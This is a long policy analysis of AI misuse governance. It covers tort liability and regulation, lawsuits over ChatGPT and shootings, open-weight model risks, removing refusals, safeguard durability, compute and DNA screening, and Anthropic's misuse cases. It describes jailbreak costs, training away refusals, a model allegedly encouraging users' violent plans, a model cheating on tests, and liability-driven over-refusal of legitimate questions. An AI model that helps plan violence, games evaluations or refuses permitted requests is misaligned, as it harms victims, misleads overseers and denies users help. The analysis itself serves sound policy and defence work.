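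A withdrawal under these rules would be easier to carry out than the June directive, because it depends on where a company offers its service. AI companies already block whole countries, which doesn't require knowing any user's nationality. Some Europeans would still get around a block, but the rest of the world would keep the model.

The Commission can keep a model out of Europe, but it can't make an American company supply one. When Washington's directive cut off European users' access to Fable 5 as well, some European lawmakers called Washington's power to do this a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed its own AI.

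## Can legal liability make companies prevent misuse?

Under liability, a company may release a model without asking permission, but has to pay if it is legally responsible for harm that follows. A regulator, by contrast, can order a company to withdraw a model before anyone gets hurt. In the United States, most of this liability comes from tort law, a largely judge-made body of law that lets injured people sue for compensation. As van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, tort law already applies to AI developers, without any new law from Congress, because everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property.

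### Why a company that pays for harm would prevent it

Compensating victims is only part of the purpose, since ordinary insurance can do that much more cheaply. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, argues that liability has to earn its keep largely through the precautions it encourages. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for accidents*, sets out the standard model. A company spends *x* on precautions, the probability of an accident *p*(*x*) falls as it spends more, and an accident does harm *h*. The total cost to society is:

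$$x + p(x)h$$

A company that pays for all the harm it causes bears both the cost of its precautions and the cost of the harm they fail to prevent. It will therefore take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, and no others.

Under strict liability, the company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the courts require. In the simple model both rules lead to the same precautions, because a company that can escape all liability by meeting the right standard will meet it. But under negligence, courts also have to work out what the company should have done, which in a misuse case could mean a jury deciding whether a classifier's threshold was reasonable.

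The rules also differ in how much risky activity they allow. A careful company pays nothing under negligence, so it has no financial reason to consider the remaining danger when deciding how widely to release a model. Shavell notes that negligence leaves the same gap for anything courts find hard to judge, including research. Legal scholar Gabriel Weil emphasizes this in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), arguing that negligence only pushes companies to adopt established safeguards, while strict liability also rewards them for inventing better ones.

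### Shavell's four conditions

Society can also control a danger by setting safety rules in advance. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay in full for the harm, whether it would be sued, and how much each system costs to run.

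AI companies know more about their own models and users' requests than any agency does. This favours liability, which lets companies choose their own precautions. But the risk of misuse also depends on who the attackers are and what they plan to do, which intelligence agencies may know more about.

Liability works poorly when the harm could exceed what the company owns. Suppose a safeguard costs $40 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. It averts an average of $100 million of harm a year, so it is well worth having. But if the company can pay at most $20 billion, the safeguard saves it only $20 million a year in expected damages, so it won't adopt it. The safeguard would make financial sense for the company only if it could pay more than $40 billion.

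*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) argues that negligence probably gives better incentives than strict liability when a company might go bankrupt. To see why, suppose in the same example that the yearly chance of catastrophe is 0.3% without the safeguard and 0.2% with it, and that courts would find a company negligent for not using it.

| | Yearly cost under strict liability | Yearly cost under negligence |
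|---|---|---|
| Without the safeguard | $60 million in expected damages | $60 million in expected damages |
| With the safeguard | $40 million for the safeguard and $40 million in expected damages | $40 million for the safeguard |

Under negligence, the company buys the safeguard because it then has no liability. However, victims normally have to prove that the missing precaution would have prevented their harm. If courts could tell which attacks the safeguard would have stopped, a company without it would face only $20 million in expected damages and would not buy it under either rule.

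**The chance of a suit.** Someone who loses their savings to a scam may never learn that the scammer used AI, let alone which model. Shavell's remedy is to raise damages to match. If a company has to pay for only one harm in 20, it should pay 20 times the harm in that case. Combining this with the previous condition, let *c* be the cost of a precaution, *Δp* the reduction in the chance of harm, *q* the chance that the company has to pay afterwards, and *A* the most it can pay. Under strict liability without extra damages, the company buys the precaution only if:

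$$c < \Delta p \times q \times \min(h, A)$$

Even a company that could pay the full $100 billion would reject the $40 million safeguard if it expected to win two lawsuits out of three.

Shavell (2012) finds that negligence has a built-in administrative cost advantage over regulation, because a court looks at a company's behaviour only after harm occurs, while a regulator has to check companies whether or not anything goes wrong. Individual lawsuits are expensive, though. Estimates he cites in his 2008 article suggest that the liability system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so supervising them in advance could be cheap compared with the harm at stake.

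Small harms from AI misuse, such as scams, often go unpunished because nobody sues. Catastrophes often do too, since no company could pay the damages. Liability should work best on crimes between these extremes, where there are identifiable victims and a chat history, and the damages are far less than the company is worth. This fits the conclusion of *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) that using both liability and regulation is generally better than relying on one.

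### A criminal between the company and the victim

Misuse also poses a difficulty that ordinary accidents don't, because the person who deliberately harmed someone is the obvious one to blame. The company can argue that this person's choice, rather than its own carelessness, caused the injury.

Van der Merwe and colleagues say that courts now tend to treat a third party's misuse as ending a company's liability only if the company could not have foreseen it. AI companies have spent years warning about misuse, so they would struggle to call it unforeseeable. But courts have a lot of freedom in applying this test, and some have protected gun manufacturers from suits over foreseeable shootings. American states may well disagree about the liability of AI companies, as they do about that of gun manufacturers.

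Liability for misuse depends largely on how specifically a company must be able to foresee it. A company can predict that somebody will use its model for fraud without predicting any particular fraud. *Acting with AI* (2026) discusses a proposal to ask only whether a general class of failure was foreseeable. The paper argues that although this could help establish a duty of care, it leaves the harder task of dividing the blame between the people and companies involved.

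A jailbreak gives the company another defence, since the user had to defeat a safeguard first. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) would allow this defence only for sophisticated jailbreaks, because otherwise a company could install a weak safeguard and blame whoever got past it. Courts could measure sophistication by the cost of finding a jailbreak, which FAR.AI has estimated. A universal jailbreak that costs about $58 to find, as on Grok 4.5, is a much weaker excuse than one that would cost more than $14,200. *Operational Agency* (2026) likewise cites the rule that another person's act does not end a defendant's liability if the act was within the risk the defendant created, although it accepts that a malicious prompt can sometimes end liability.

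If the attacker could easily have found the same information with a search engine, the victim will find it hard to prove that the model provided any uplift. A company therefore has the same reason to dispute uplift in court as Anthropic had when the GAO published its test.

### Strict liability or negligence for misuse?

Ramakrishnan thinks a general rule of strict liability for misuse would go much too far. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into someone's cryptocurrency wallet. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay for the theft even though it had only built a model that teaches very well.

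Ramakrishnan's main objection is that AI companies receive only part of the value they create, so liability could lead them to set a classifier's threshold too low. In the earlier example, the system should block requests with more than a 0.1% chance of being malicious. If the company bears all of the harm but earns only a tenth of the value of a useful answer, its best threshold falls to about 0.01%, and it will refuse many requests it should answer. For example, he says a company that pays whenever someone misuses an answer about safe doses of a common medicine may train its model to say too little.

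Weil would address the missing value by subsidizing useful AI, and leave companies liable for all of the harm. The subsidies could keep a valuable company in business, but Ramakrishnan replies that they wouldn't change how the company treats a particular request. A developer with a large government grant would still save money by refusing the question about medicine. To change that, the subsidy would have to reward individual answers, which no government is likely to manage. Ramakrishnan has the better argument on this point.

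A narrower proposal would apply strict liability only to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Over-blocking matters less there because few people legitimately need the answers. Courts would probably resist, since they have usually applied this kind of liability to people who use dangerous things rather than those who sell them. Legislators could change that, but Ramakrishnan also doubts that they could define the category. Even if running a whole cyberattack is abnormally dangerous, it is unclear whether finding a flaw in complicated software should count too. Defining the category seems more manageable in biology, where BioTIER's specialists have already tried to separate catastrophic knowledge from ordinary research.

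Under negligence law, judges can adjust the limits of liability case by case, sometimes in the company's favour. They can rule that a defendant had no duty, as they have for car dealers, who don't have to check whether their customers hold a driving licence. If judges ruled similarly for AI companies, tort law would give those companies little reason to check their users' identities.

### Charging companies for near misses

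A catastrophe could cause more harm than a company can pay for, so Weil proposes penalizing companies for near misses. When a smaller incident reveals that a model could have caused a disaster, the court would compensate the victim and add punitive damages for the disaster that could have happened.

In his example, an AI system tricks people into joining a dangerous drug trial, and 100 participants suffer $100,000 of harm each. Ordinary damages come to $10 million. The jury also decides that using the system carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Split among the participants, that would give each another $20 million. The system in this example acted against its users' wishes, but the same method could apply to misuse. For instance, a criminal might use a model to disable one clinic with a technique that could have shut down hospitals nationwide.

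Weil acknowledges that current law is an obstacle. Punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, and courts are reluctant to award a large multiple of the ordinary damages. In this example, they would have to award 200 times the ordinary damages. The amount also depends heavily on the jury's estimate of the risk, and a jury that put it at 0.02% would award a tenth as much. Weil answers that regulators have to estimate the same risks before an incident has given them any evidence.

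The scheme also depends on near misses occurring. In the online discussion *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, one reader worried that the scheme would discourage only small incidents. Weil agreed that companies might eliminate these warning signs without doing much to prevent catastrophes, and would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways to prevent the smaller harm also reduce the larger risk. This restriction helps, but it doesn't address the fact that a near miss involving misuse may injure nobody. If police arrest someone halfway through building a weapon with a chatbot's help, the company has had an alarming near miss, but nobody has an injury to sue over.

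### Compulsory insurance

Weil also wants companies to carry liability insurance, with the required amount rising as a model's capabilities become more dangerous. The framework he was due to present at Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) still included this requirement.

Insurance would turn a remote threat into a regular expense. In the earlier example, a company with full cover for the $100 billion catastrophe would see its fair premium fall by $100 million a year if it adopted the safeguard, so it would be willing to spend the $40 million. The insurer would also assess whether the model was safe, probably more cautiously than the company. A company that could neither afford a policy nor raise enough money to cover the risk itself would be unable to release the model, which is close to a licensing system run by insurers.

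This works only if insurers can see how careful a company is. Shavell explains that when they can't, full cover removes the company's reason to take care, so insurers typically sell partial cover. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that insurers normally limit how much they will pay, and may be unable to price such uncertain and large risks. Suppose the limit were $10 billion and the company could pay another $20 billion itself. The safeguard would then save the company $30 million a year in premiums and expected damages combined, so it would again decline to spend the $40 million.

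In 1957, the Price-Anderson Act required US nuclear operators to carry insurance but capped what they would owe after an accident. Weil opposes a similar cap for AI because the public would bear the worst losses, which are the ones he most wants companies to prevent. But without a cap, it isn't clear that anyone would sell the insurance. Compulsory insurance looks promising for harms of up to a few billion dollars, but much less promising for the catastrophes that motivate it.

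### Writing the duty into law

Legislators could also require AI companies by statute to take care to prevent misuse. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senate negotiators were drafting a bill in September 2026 that would require developers of the most advanced models to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators had not published a text, so it was unclear whether victims could sue under this requirement or only the government could enforce it. The draft would also override state AI laws. Since tort law is mostly state law, a broadly worded override could block suits that victims can bring today. In October, Representative Pramila Jayapal proposed a charter system for AI companies that also includes a duty to prevent systemic risks, though *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters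 for AI Companies* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that it is still a framework and not a bill.

A statutory duty would make it harder for a judge to dismiss a case because the company owed the victim no duty of care. It would not define reasonable care, but industry standards can help to do so, because courts already treat a failure to follow them as strong evidence of negligence. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI standards carry legal force for this reason. A company that ignored common practice on classifiers could therefore be found negligent, even where no regulation required them.

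Some companies would like a law that protects them from lawsuits as long as they follow specified rules. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that such a law would give companies less reason to do more than the rules require, and could freeze safety practices at an early stage.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have helped victims prove a company was at fault, but in 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal. The European Union still has a revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, including AI systems. National laws must apply it to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Individuals can claim for death, injury, damaged property or lost data without proving negligence, but they have to show that the product was defective. If they do, the company can't reduce what it owes them just because a third party's act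 contributed to the damage. This partly removes the difficulty of holding companies liable when criminals misuse their products, but courts will still have to decide whether a successful jailbreak means that a chatbot is defective.

### The cases against OpenAI

American courts are considering several suits over violence by people who used ChatGPT. None appears to have produced a ruling on whether OpenAI is liable for what a user did.

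The family of Tiru Chabba, one of two people killed in a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, sued OpenAI in May 2026. The family claims that the accused gunman, who has pleaded not guilty, exchanged thousands of messages with ChatGPT, and that it encouraged his delusions and helped him plan the attack (Gold, 2026, *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim's family alleges in new lawsuit*). The family alleges gross negligence and a defective product, among other things, and seeks punitive damages, according to The Straits Times' *Family of Florida mass shooting victim sues OpenAI in US court*. Florida's attorney general has also opened a criminal investigation into the company.

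OpenAI responds that ChatGPT gave factual answers available in public sources and did not encourage the shooting at FSU. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. OpenAI has also relied on the constitutional right to free speech, a defense that a victim's widow disputes, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. DeBois (2026) reports in *Victim of FSU mass shooting sues ChatGPT for role in crime* that a woman injured in the attack has since filed another suit.

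Other cases fit the definition of misuse less well, because the plaintiffs say the chatbot helped create the user's harmful intentions. One concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. In April 2026 a federal judge let his estate's suit continue alongside a separate state case over his mother's death, but Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the ruling was procedural. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then helped her plan his murder.

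The largest group of cases arose from a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, in which the shooter killed eight people before dying by suicide. Seven victims' families sued OpenAI in April. Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, reported in September that 30 new suits over the shooting had brought the number of consumer-harm cases against the company above 50. The families have an advantage that the Florida plaintiffs may lack, because OpenAI's staff had flagged the shooter's account internally and Altman apologised in April for the company's failure to alert the authorities. The families allege that OpenAI knew about the plan eight months before the attack.

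These facts make it harder for OpenAI to argue that it could not have known. They could also discourage other companies from reviewing suspicious conversations, since a company that never looks has no internal warning for a plaintiff to find. Ramakrishnan considers this one of the most serious defects of liability, because society depends on AI companies to discover and report the dangers of their own models. He concludes that liability must be combined with regulation that makes companies investigate. Courts could reduce the problem by also treating a failure to use readily available monitoring as negligent, and legislators could count good records as evidence of care.

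OpenAI, at least, seems to have responded by monitoring accounts more closely. In April it said that human reviewers check accounts flagged by its systems and decide whether to notify the authorities. The first Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, Altman's apology and a great deal of bad publicity all came that same month, so it is hard to know how much the threat of damages influenced the company.

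## What can either approach do about models anyone can download?

OpenAI can review a suspicious ChatGPT account because ChatGPT runs on the company's servers. It could not do this for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The developer usually won't know whether the user is a thief or a hospital that wants to keep patient records in the building.

### Why both approaches weaken

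A model's trained refusals are stored in its weights, so anyone who has the weights can train them away. Classifiers and monitoring are separate software that they can leave out. The developer has no accounts to verify or suspend, and if it discovers a weakness, it can't repair the copies people already have. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the misuse risk from open-weight models with dangerous capabilities as "persistent and irreversible."

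Anthropic weakened the refusals of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, while leaving most of its other abilities intact, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026). Attackers may not need to take this step. When the security firm Irregular gave the unmodified model 13 simulated cyberattacks to carry out, it refused none and completed three, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026).

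When people use an open model through a hosting company, the company can still run classifiers and check its customers. That should stop careless offenders, but a determined one can change hosts or buy hardware to run the model.

Openness also helps defenders. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, considers this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

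### How far behind open models are

The most capable models are generally closed, so the danger from open ones depends on how quickly they catch up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

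UK AISI published its own estimate for cyberattacks in July. It gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in software, and longer exercises in simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The main long exercise was a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in that exercise as Opus 4.5, released the previous November.

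| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Cyberattack skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyberattack skills | 6 to 7 months |

UK AISI had measured a cyber gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so it concluded that the gap was narrowing. Epoch uses different tests, so its October figure for GLM-5.3 doesn't show that the gap has widened again. The choice of test matters a lot. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits for flaws in Google's Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for its own Mythos Preview. Anthropic had given selected partners Mythos Preview in April, less than five months before Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August.

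Such comparisons may make open models look better than they are. When Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source software, code the model had memorized in training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Closed models also draw on memorized code, so it is unclear whether open or closed models gain more from it. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones, so a lag that looks like four months may be closer to eight.

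Measuring the lag in months can also understate the difference in ability if the best closed models have just improved sharply. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2, but CAISI reports that it scored 32% on the same Chrome benchmark, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. UK AISI warns that its estimate does not predict how soon open models will match closed models' large jump in April.

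Open models are cheap to run, which partly makes up for the gap. UK AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. But extra attempts help only with tasks the model can sometimes do, and DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far through the attack than GLM-5.2.

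### What the delay is worth

When a company restricts a closed model to vetted users, it keeps that level of capability from everyone else only until an open model catches up. In cybersecurity, programmes like Glasswing and Daybreak therefore give defenders a head start of roughly four to seven months. How much this helps depends on how defenders use the time.

Some have used it well. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after getting access to Mythos Preview, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits the improvement partly to the restricted model and partly to the company's better techniques for directing AI models and filtering their results.

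A security patch protects people only once they install it, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 18 recent Firefox security patches, and the model built working exploits for eight of the flaws without help. By October, an open model, GLM-5.3, could do similar work. Epoch AI reports that it turned security fixes Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

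Suppose half of the remaining vulnerable machines receive a fix each month. After four months, about 6% are still exposed, and after seven months, less than 1%. If fixing half of the remaining machines takes six months instead, as it might with old hospital equipment, 63% are still exposed after four months and 45% after seven. Restricting a model for a few months can therefore do much more to protect browsers that update themselves than the systems that are hardest to repair.

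The delay probably helps even less against biological weapons. UK AISI's figures cover only cyberattacks, so the lag in biology may be different, but a few months is little time to build vaccine factories or install better ventilation. Measures that still work after a model is public matter more for biological weapons than for software flaws.

### Safeguards that stay in the weights

Filtering the training data may be the main technical safeguard left in an open model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text about biological threats. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training and didn't noticeably reduce the models' other abilities.

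They then attacked their own models by training them on the missing material. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of text, more than ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods applied after training could resist. Still, 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the 550 billion originally used to train each model, so an attacker who could collect that much specialised text would need far less computing power than the original developer. Filtering mostly stops people who lack the expertise to find and sort the material, and those are also the people a model would help most.

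The models in the experiment are tiny compared with GLM-5.3, and larger models may work out some of what the filter removed from the ordinary science that remains. The team measured dangerous knowledge mainly with multiple-choice questions, which only roughly indicate whether a model could help someone in a laboratory. The team also confirmed that filtered models can still use dangerous information that appears in the conversation.

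Tamper resistance is a more ambitious approach, in which developers train a model so that later attempts to restore harmful abilities either fail or make the model useless. Tamirisa and colleagues reported in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that their safeguards survived hundreds of steps of hostile training. Qi and colleagues re-examined this and another method in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), and found that small changes to the test could make the protection fail. A developer can test only the attacks it thinks of, and it can't respond to new ones after release. Tamper resistance is therefore not yet a sound basis for releasing a dangerous model.

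Filtering is harder in cybersecurity, but Chinese companies are now trying something like it. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and that Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, says removing cyber-related material from training is imperfect but balances cost and effectiveness well. Its success will depend mainly on whether outsiders can cheaply train the skills back in.

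### Conditions on releasing weights

A developer has full control of a model only until it publishes the weights. In August, Z.ai announced that it would delay releasing GLM-5.3 by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners evaluated the model before Z.ai released it. Two weeks is enough to warn the makers of some vulnerable software, but most organisations can't repair their systems that quickly. Alibaba went further and withheld the weights of the latest edition of its flagship Qwen model.

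A company that wants to set a stricter condition has to decide what result would stop a release. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before publishing its weights in 2025. On a test of practical laboratory troubleshooting, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. Other open models did about as well, so the release could add only a little to what was already available. Comparing a model with those already available is a sensible way to judge one release, but many small additions can add up to a large one even if no single release seems to be the problem. Zhang notes that governments recognise withholding weights as one of the strongest safeguards, yet have no clear mechanism for deciding when to use it.

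Governments could instead require a licence before anyone publishes the weights of a highly capable model. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary reviews did not cover open models at the time of its report. A compulsory American system would face a constitutional challenge because publishing weights might count as speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers that question unsettled and argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections regardless. There is also commercial opposition. In December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open weights, citing lower costs across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

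An American licence also wouldn't bind the Chinese companies behind GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek, but Chinese law would. In October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. "World-leading" language models could also face limits on deployment abroad. Ding and Anderson link Chinese developers' recent caution to this proposal. If they're right, a draft rule has already influenced what companies release, which technical researchers working on open models have struggled to do. However, the ban would only work for long if every country with a capable developer had a similar one, and it can't recall GLM-5.3.

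It is harder to hold a developer liable for a model it releases openly than for one it runs itself. The developer has no chat history to show what the criminal did, and it can argue that someone else removed the safeguards. In the earlier example, a $40 million safeguard averts $100 million of expected harm a year. If developers expect to pay for only one harm in 20, that safeguard saves even a rich developer only $5 million a year. Victims may also struggle to collect damages from a company in another country. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, although a company that releases weights to promote a paid service may not qualify.

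Courts could still ask whether the decision to publish a model's weights was reasonable. This would encourage developers to test the model with its refusals removed, since they know somebody will remove them. But a company that gives a model away earns little of the value the model creates, so a strict rule might lead cautious companies to stop publishing weights while less cautious ones continue.

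### Checking who rents computing power

Running or training a large model takes specialised chips, which many people rent from cloud companies. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require these companies to identify customers who use enough computing power to develop the most advanced models. The government would set the threshold for computing power with industry and adjust it over time. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers. Officials would build the capacity to enforce the scheme and persuade other countries to adopt it. Cloud access is easier to control than a chip someone has already bought, because a provider can suspend it at any time.

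In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a related rule that would have required cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also restricted Fable 5, set out the plan in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The rule was still only a proposal in March 2025, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

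In mid-November 2026, BIS issued a different rule, aimed at Chinese and other restricted companies that rent American chips in third countries. Chip exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide such companies with computing power above a threshold, equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. Exporters must look into who owns their customers, and if a foreign data centre can't supply enough information, BIS will presume that the exporter knows of a violation. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the legal authority for all of this. The rule takes effect only when it is published in the Federal Register, and it had not been published by 18 November.

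Rules like these can affect who builds the next open model, but they do little to stop people from misusing an existing one. GLM-5.3 Flash, the smaller version of Z.ai's model, has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte per parameter, it would fit on a single server with eight H100s, which is about 1% of the new threshold. A threshold low enough to cover someone renting one such server would also cover a great many universities and small businesses, and providers would have to identify the criminals among them.

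### Chokepoints outside the model

DNA synthesis is one chokepoint for biological weapons. Attackers may need DNA they can't make themselves, and the companies that sell it can check the order. The check works the same way whether the customer's plan came from Claude, a modified copy of GLM-5.3 or a textbook.

To screen an order, the provider compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins and checks whether the customer is a real person with a legitimate reason to want it. If software flags a match, an expert reviews the order and may ask for more information. A match alone doesn't prove bad intent, because many harmless organisms share genes with dangerous ones. Screening combines a technical safeguard with access governance, and a provider that does only one is easier to deceive.

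Much of this screening has been voluntary. In the United States, a 2024 White House framework told researchers with federal funding to buy only from providers that screen. An executive order in May 2025 gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, and they missed the deadline. At the start of 2026, no federal law required every provider to screen orders. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill early that year to require this, and Amodei supports compulsory screening in his January essay. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024. The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, but the act needs approval from the European Parliament and national governments.

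Tests have exposed serious weaknesses in providers' screening. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to buy fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people, and 36 of 38 providers shipped them. The fragments were harmless on their own, and turning them into a virus would have taken considerable skill, but an attacker could have obtained them from almost any of those providers.

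AI can also make screening harder. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann and colleagues used AI to design more than 70,000 altered versions of dangerous proteins that might still work but look unfamiliar to screening software. The software missed many of them. After developers updated it, it caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. The researchers tested the designs only on computers and did not make the proteins, so they could not say how many of the remaining 3% would be dangerous. Providers can apply updates like this to every future order, but the developer of an open model can't update the copies people have already downloaded.

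The case for chokepoints such as DNA screening is that they depend less than any other measure on how robust or open AI models are, because someone who jailbreaks a model still has to obtain the DNA. Improving screening also requires the cooperation of a limited number of suppliers, not everyone who might publish a model. But an attacker may find a careless supplier abroad, buy a machine that makes DNA, or start from a natural sample. Screening therefore works best if every supplier does it, including the makers of those machines.

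Cyberattacks have few physical steps of this kind. An attacker with a computer and a downloaded model can search for flaws, write an exploit and send it without ordering anything a supplier would check. Attackers can sometimes be stopped when they rent servers or collect a ransom, but they can use stolen computers instead, and spies and saboteurs don't need a ransom. Defenders have to rely mainly on repairing software and limiting the damage from a break-in, so the few months before open models catch up matter much more in cybersecurity than in biology.

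## What has stopped people who tried to misuse AI?

Tests can show whether a safeguard breaks, but much less about what real attackers do when it holds. The best public evidence on that comes from threat reports, in which AI companies describe people they have caught misusing their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, mainly by banning the accounts involved. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company finds suspicious activity through detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources.

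The table describes eight of these cases. All involve Claude, and Anthropic chose them as the most notable and novel it had found, so they are not a typical sample. The last column is inference from the facts Anthropic gives.

| Who | How far they got | What stopped or exposed them | Would an identity check have helped? (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected Russian state spies | Targeted more than 20 organisations and took email records from at least eight | Anthropic's investigation; first clue not given | Unlikely, because a state can supply false identities |
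| A French-speaking political hacker | Broke into at least 14 of 42 targets | Anthropic's investigation; first clue not given | No, because the hacker used real customers' access |
| An Iranian malware developer | Built and tested spying software | Refusals of most openly malicious requests, then bans; first clue not given | Probably, because the developer relied on many free accounts |
| Weapons engineers in northern Yemen | Test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success | Blocks on many requests, an internal investigation, then bans | Probably, if it confirmed where they were |
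| A platform serving virologists | Got no help with a grant application, but the research continued | A classifier, then bans; the operator soon returned | Only if it covered the platform's own customers |
| A bird flu researcher | Got weeks of help from weak models | Classifiers on stronger models, then a ban; first clue not given | Probably, though the researcher might have had good credentials |
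| A Russian propagandist in the Central African Republic | Broadcast propaganda on local radio every day | A tip from outside investigators, then a ban | Unlikely, because the work resembled ordinary journalism |
| A Chinese dating-app company | Deceived at least 25,000 people in two weeks | Bans; first clue not given | Perhaps, if it covered resellers |

In five of the eight cases, Anthropic doesn't say what first alerted it to the misuse, so the report is better evidence of how far people got than of which measure caught them.

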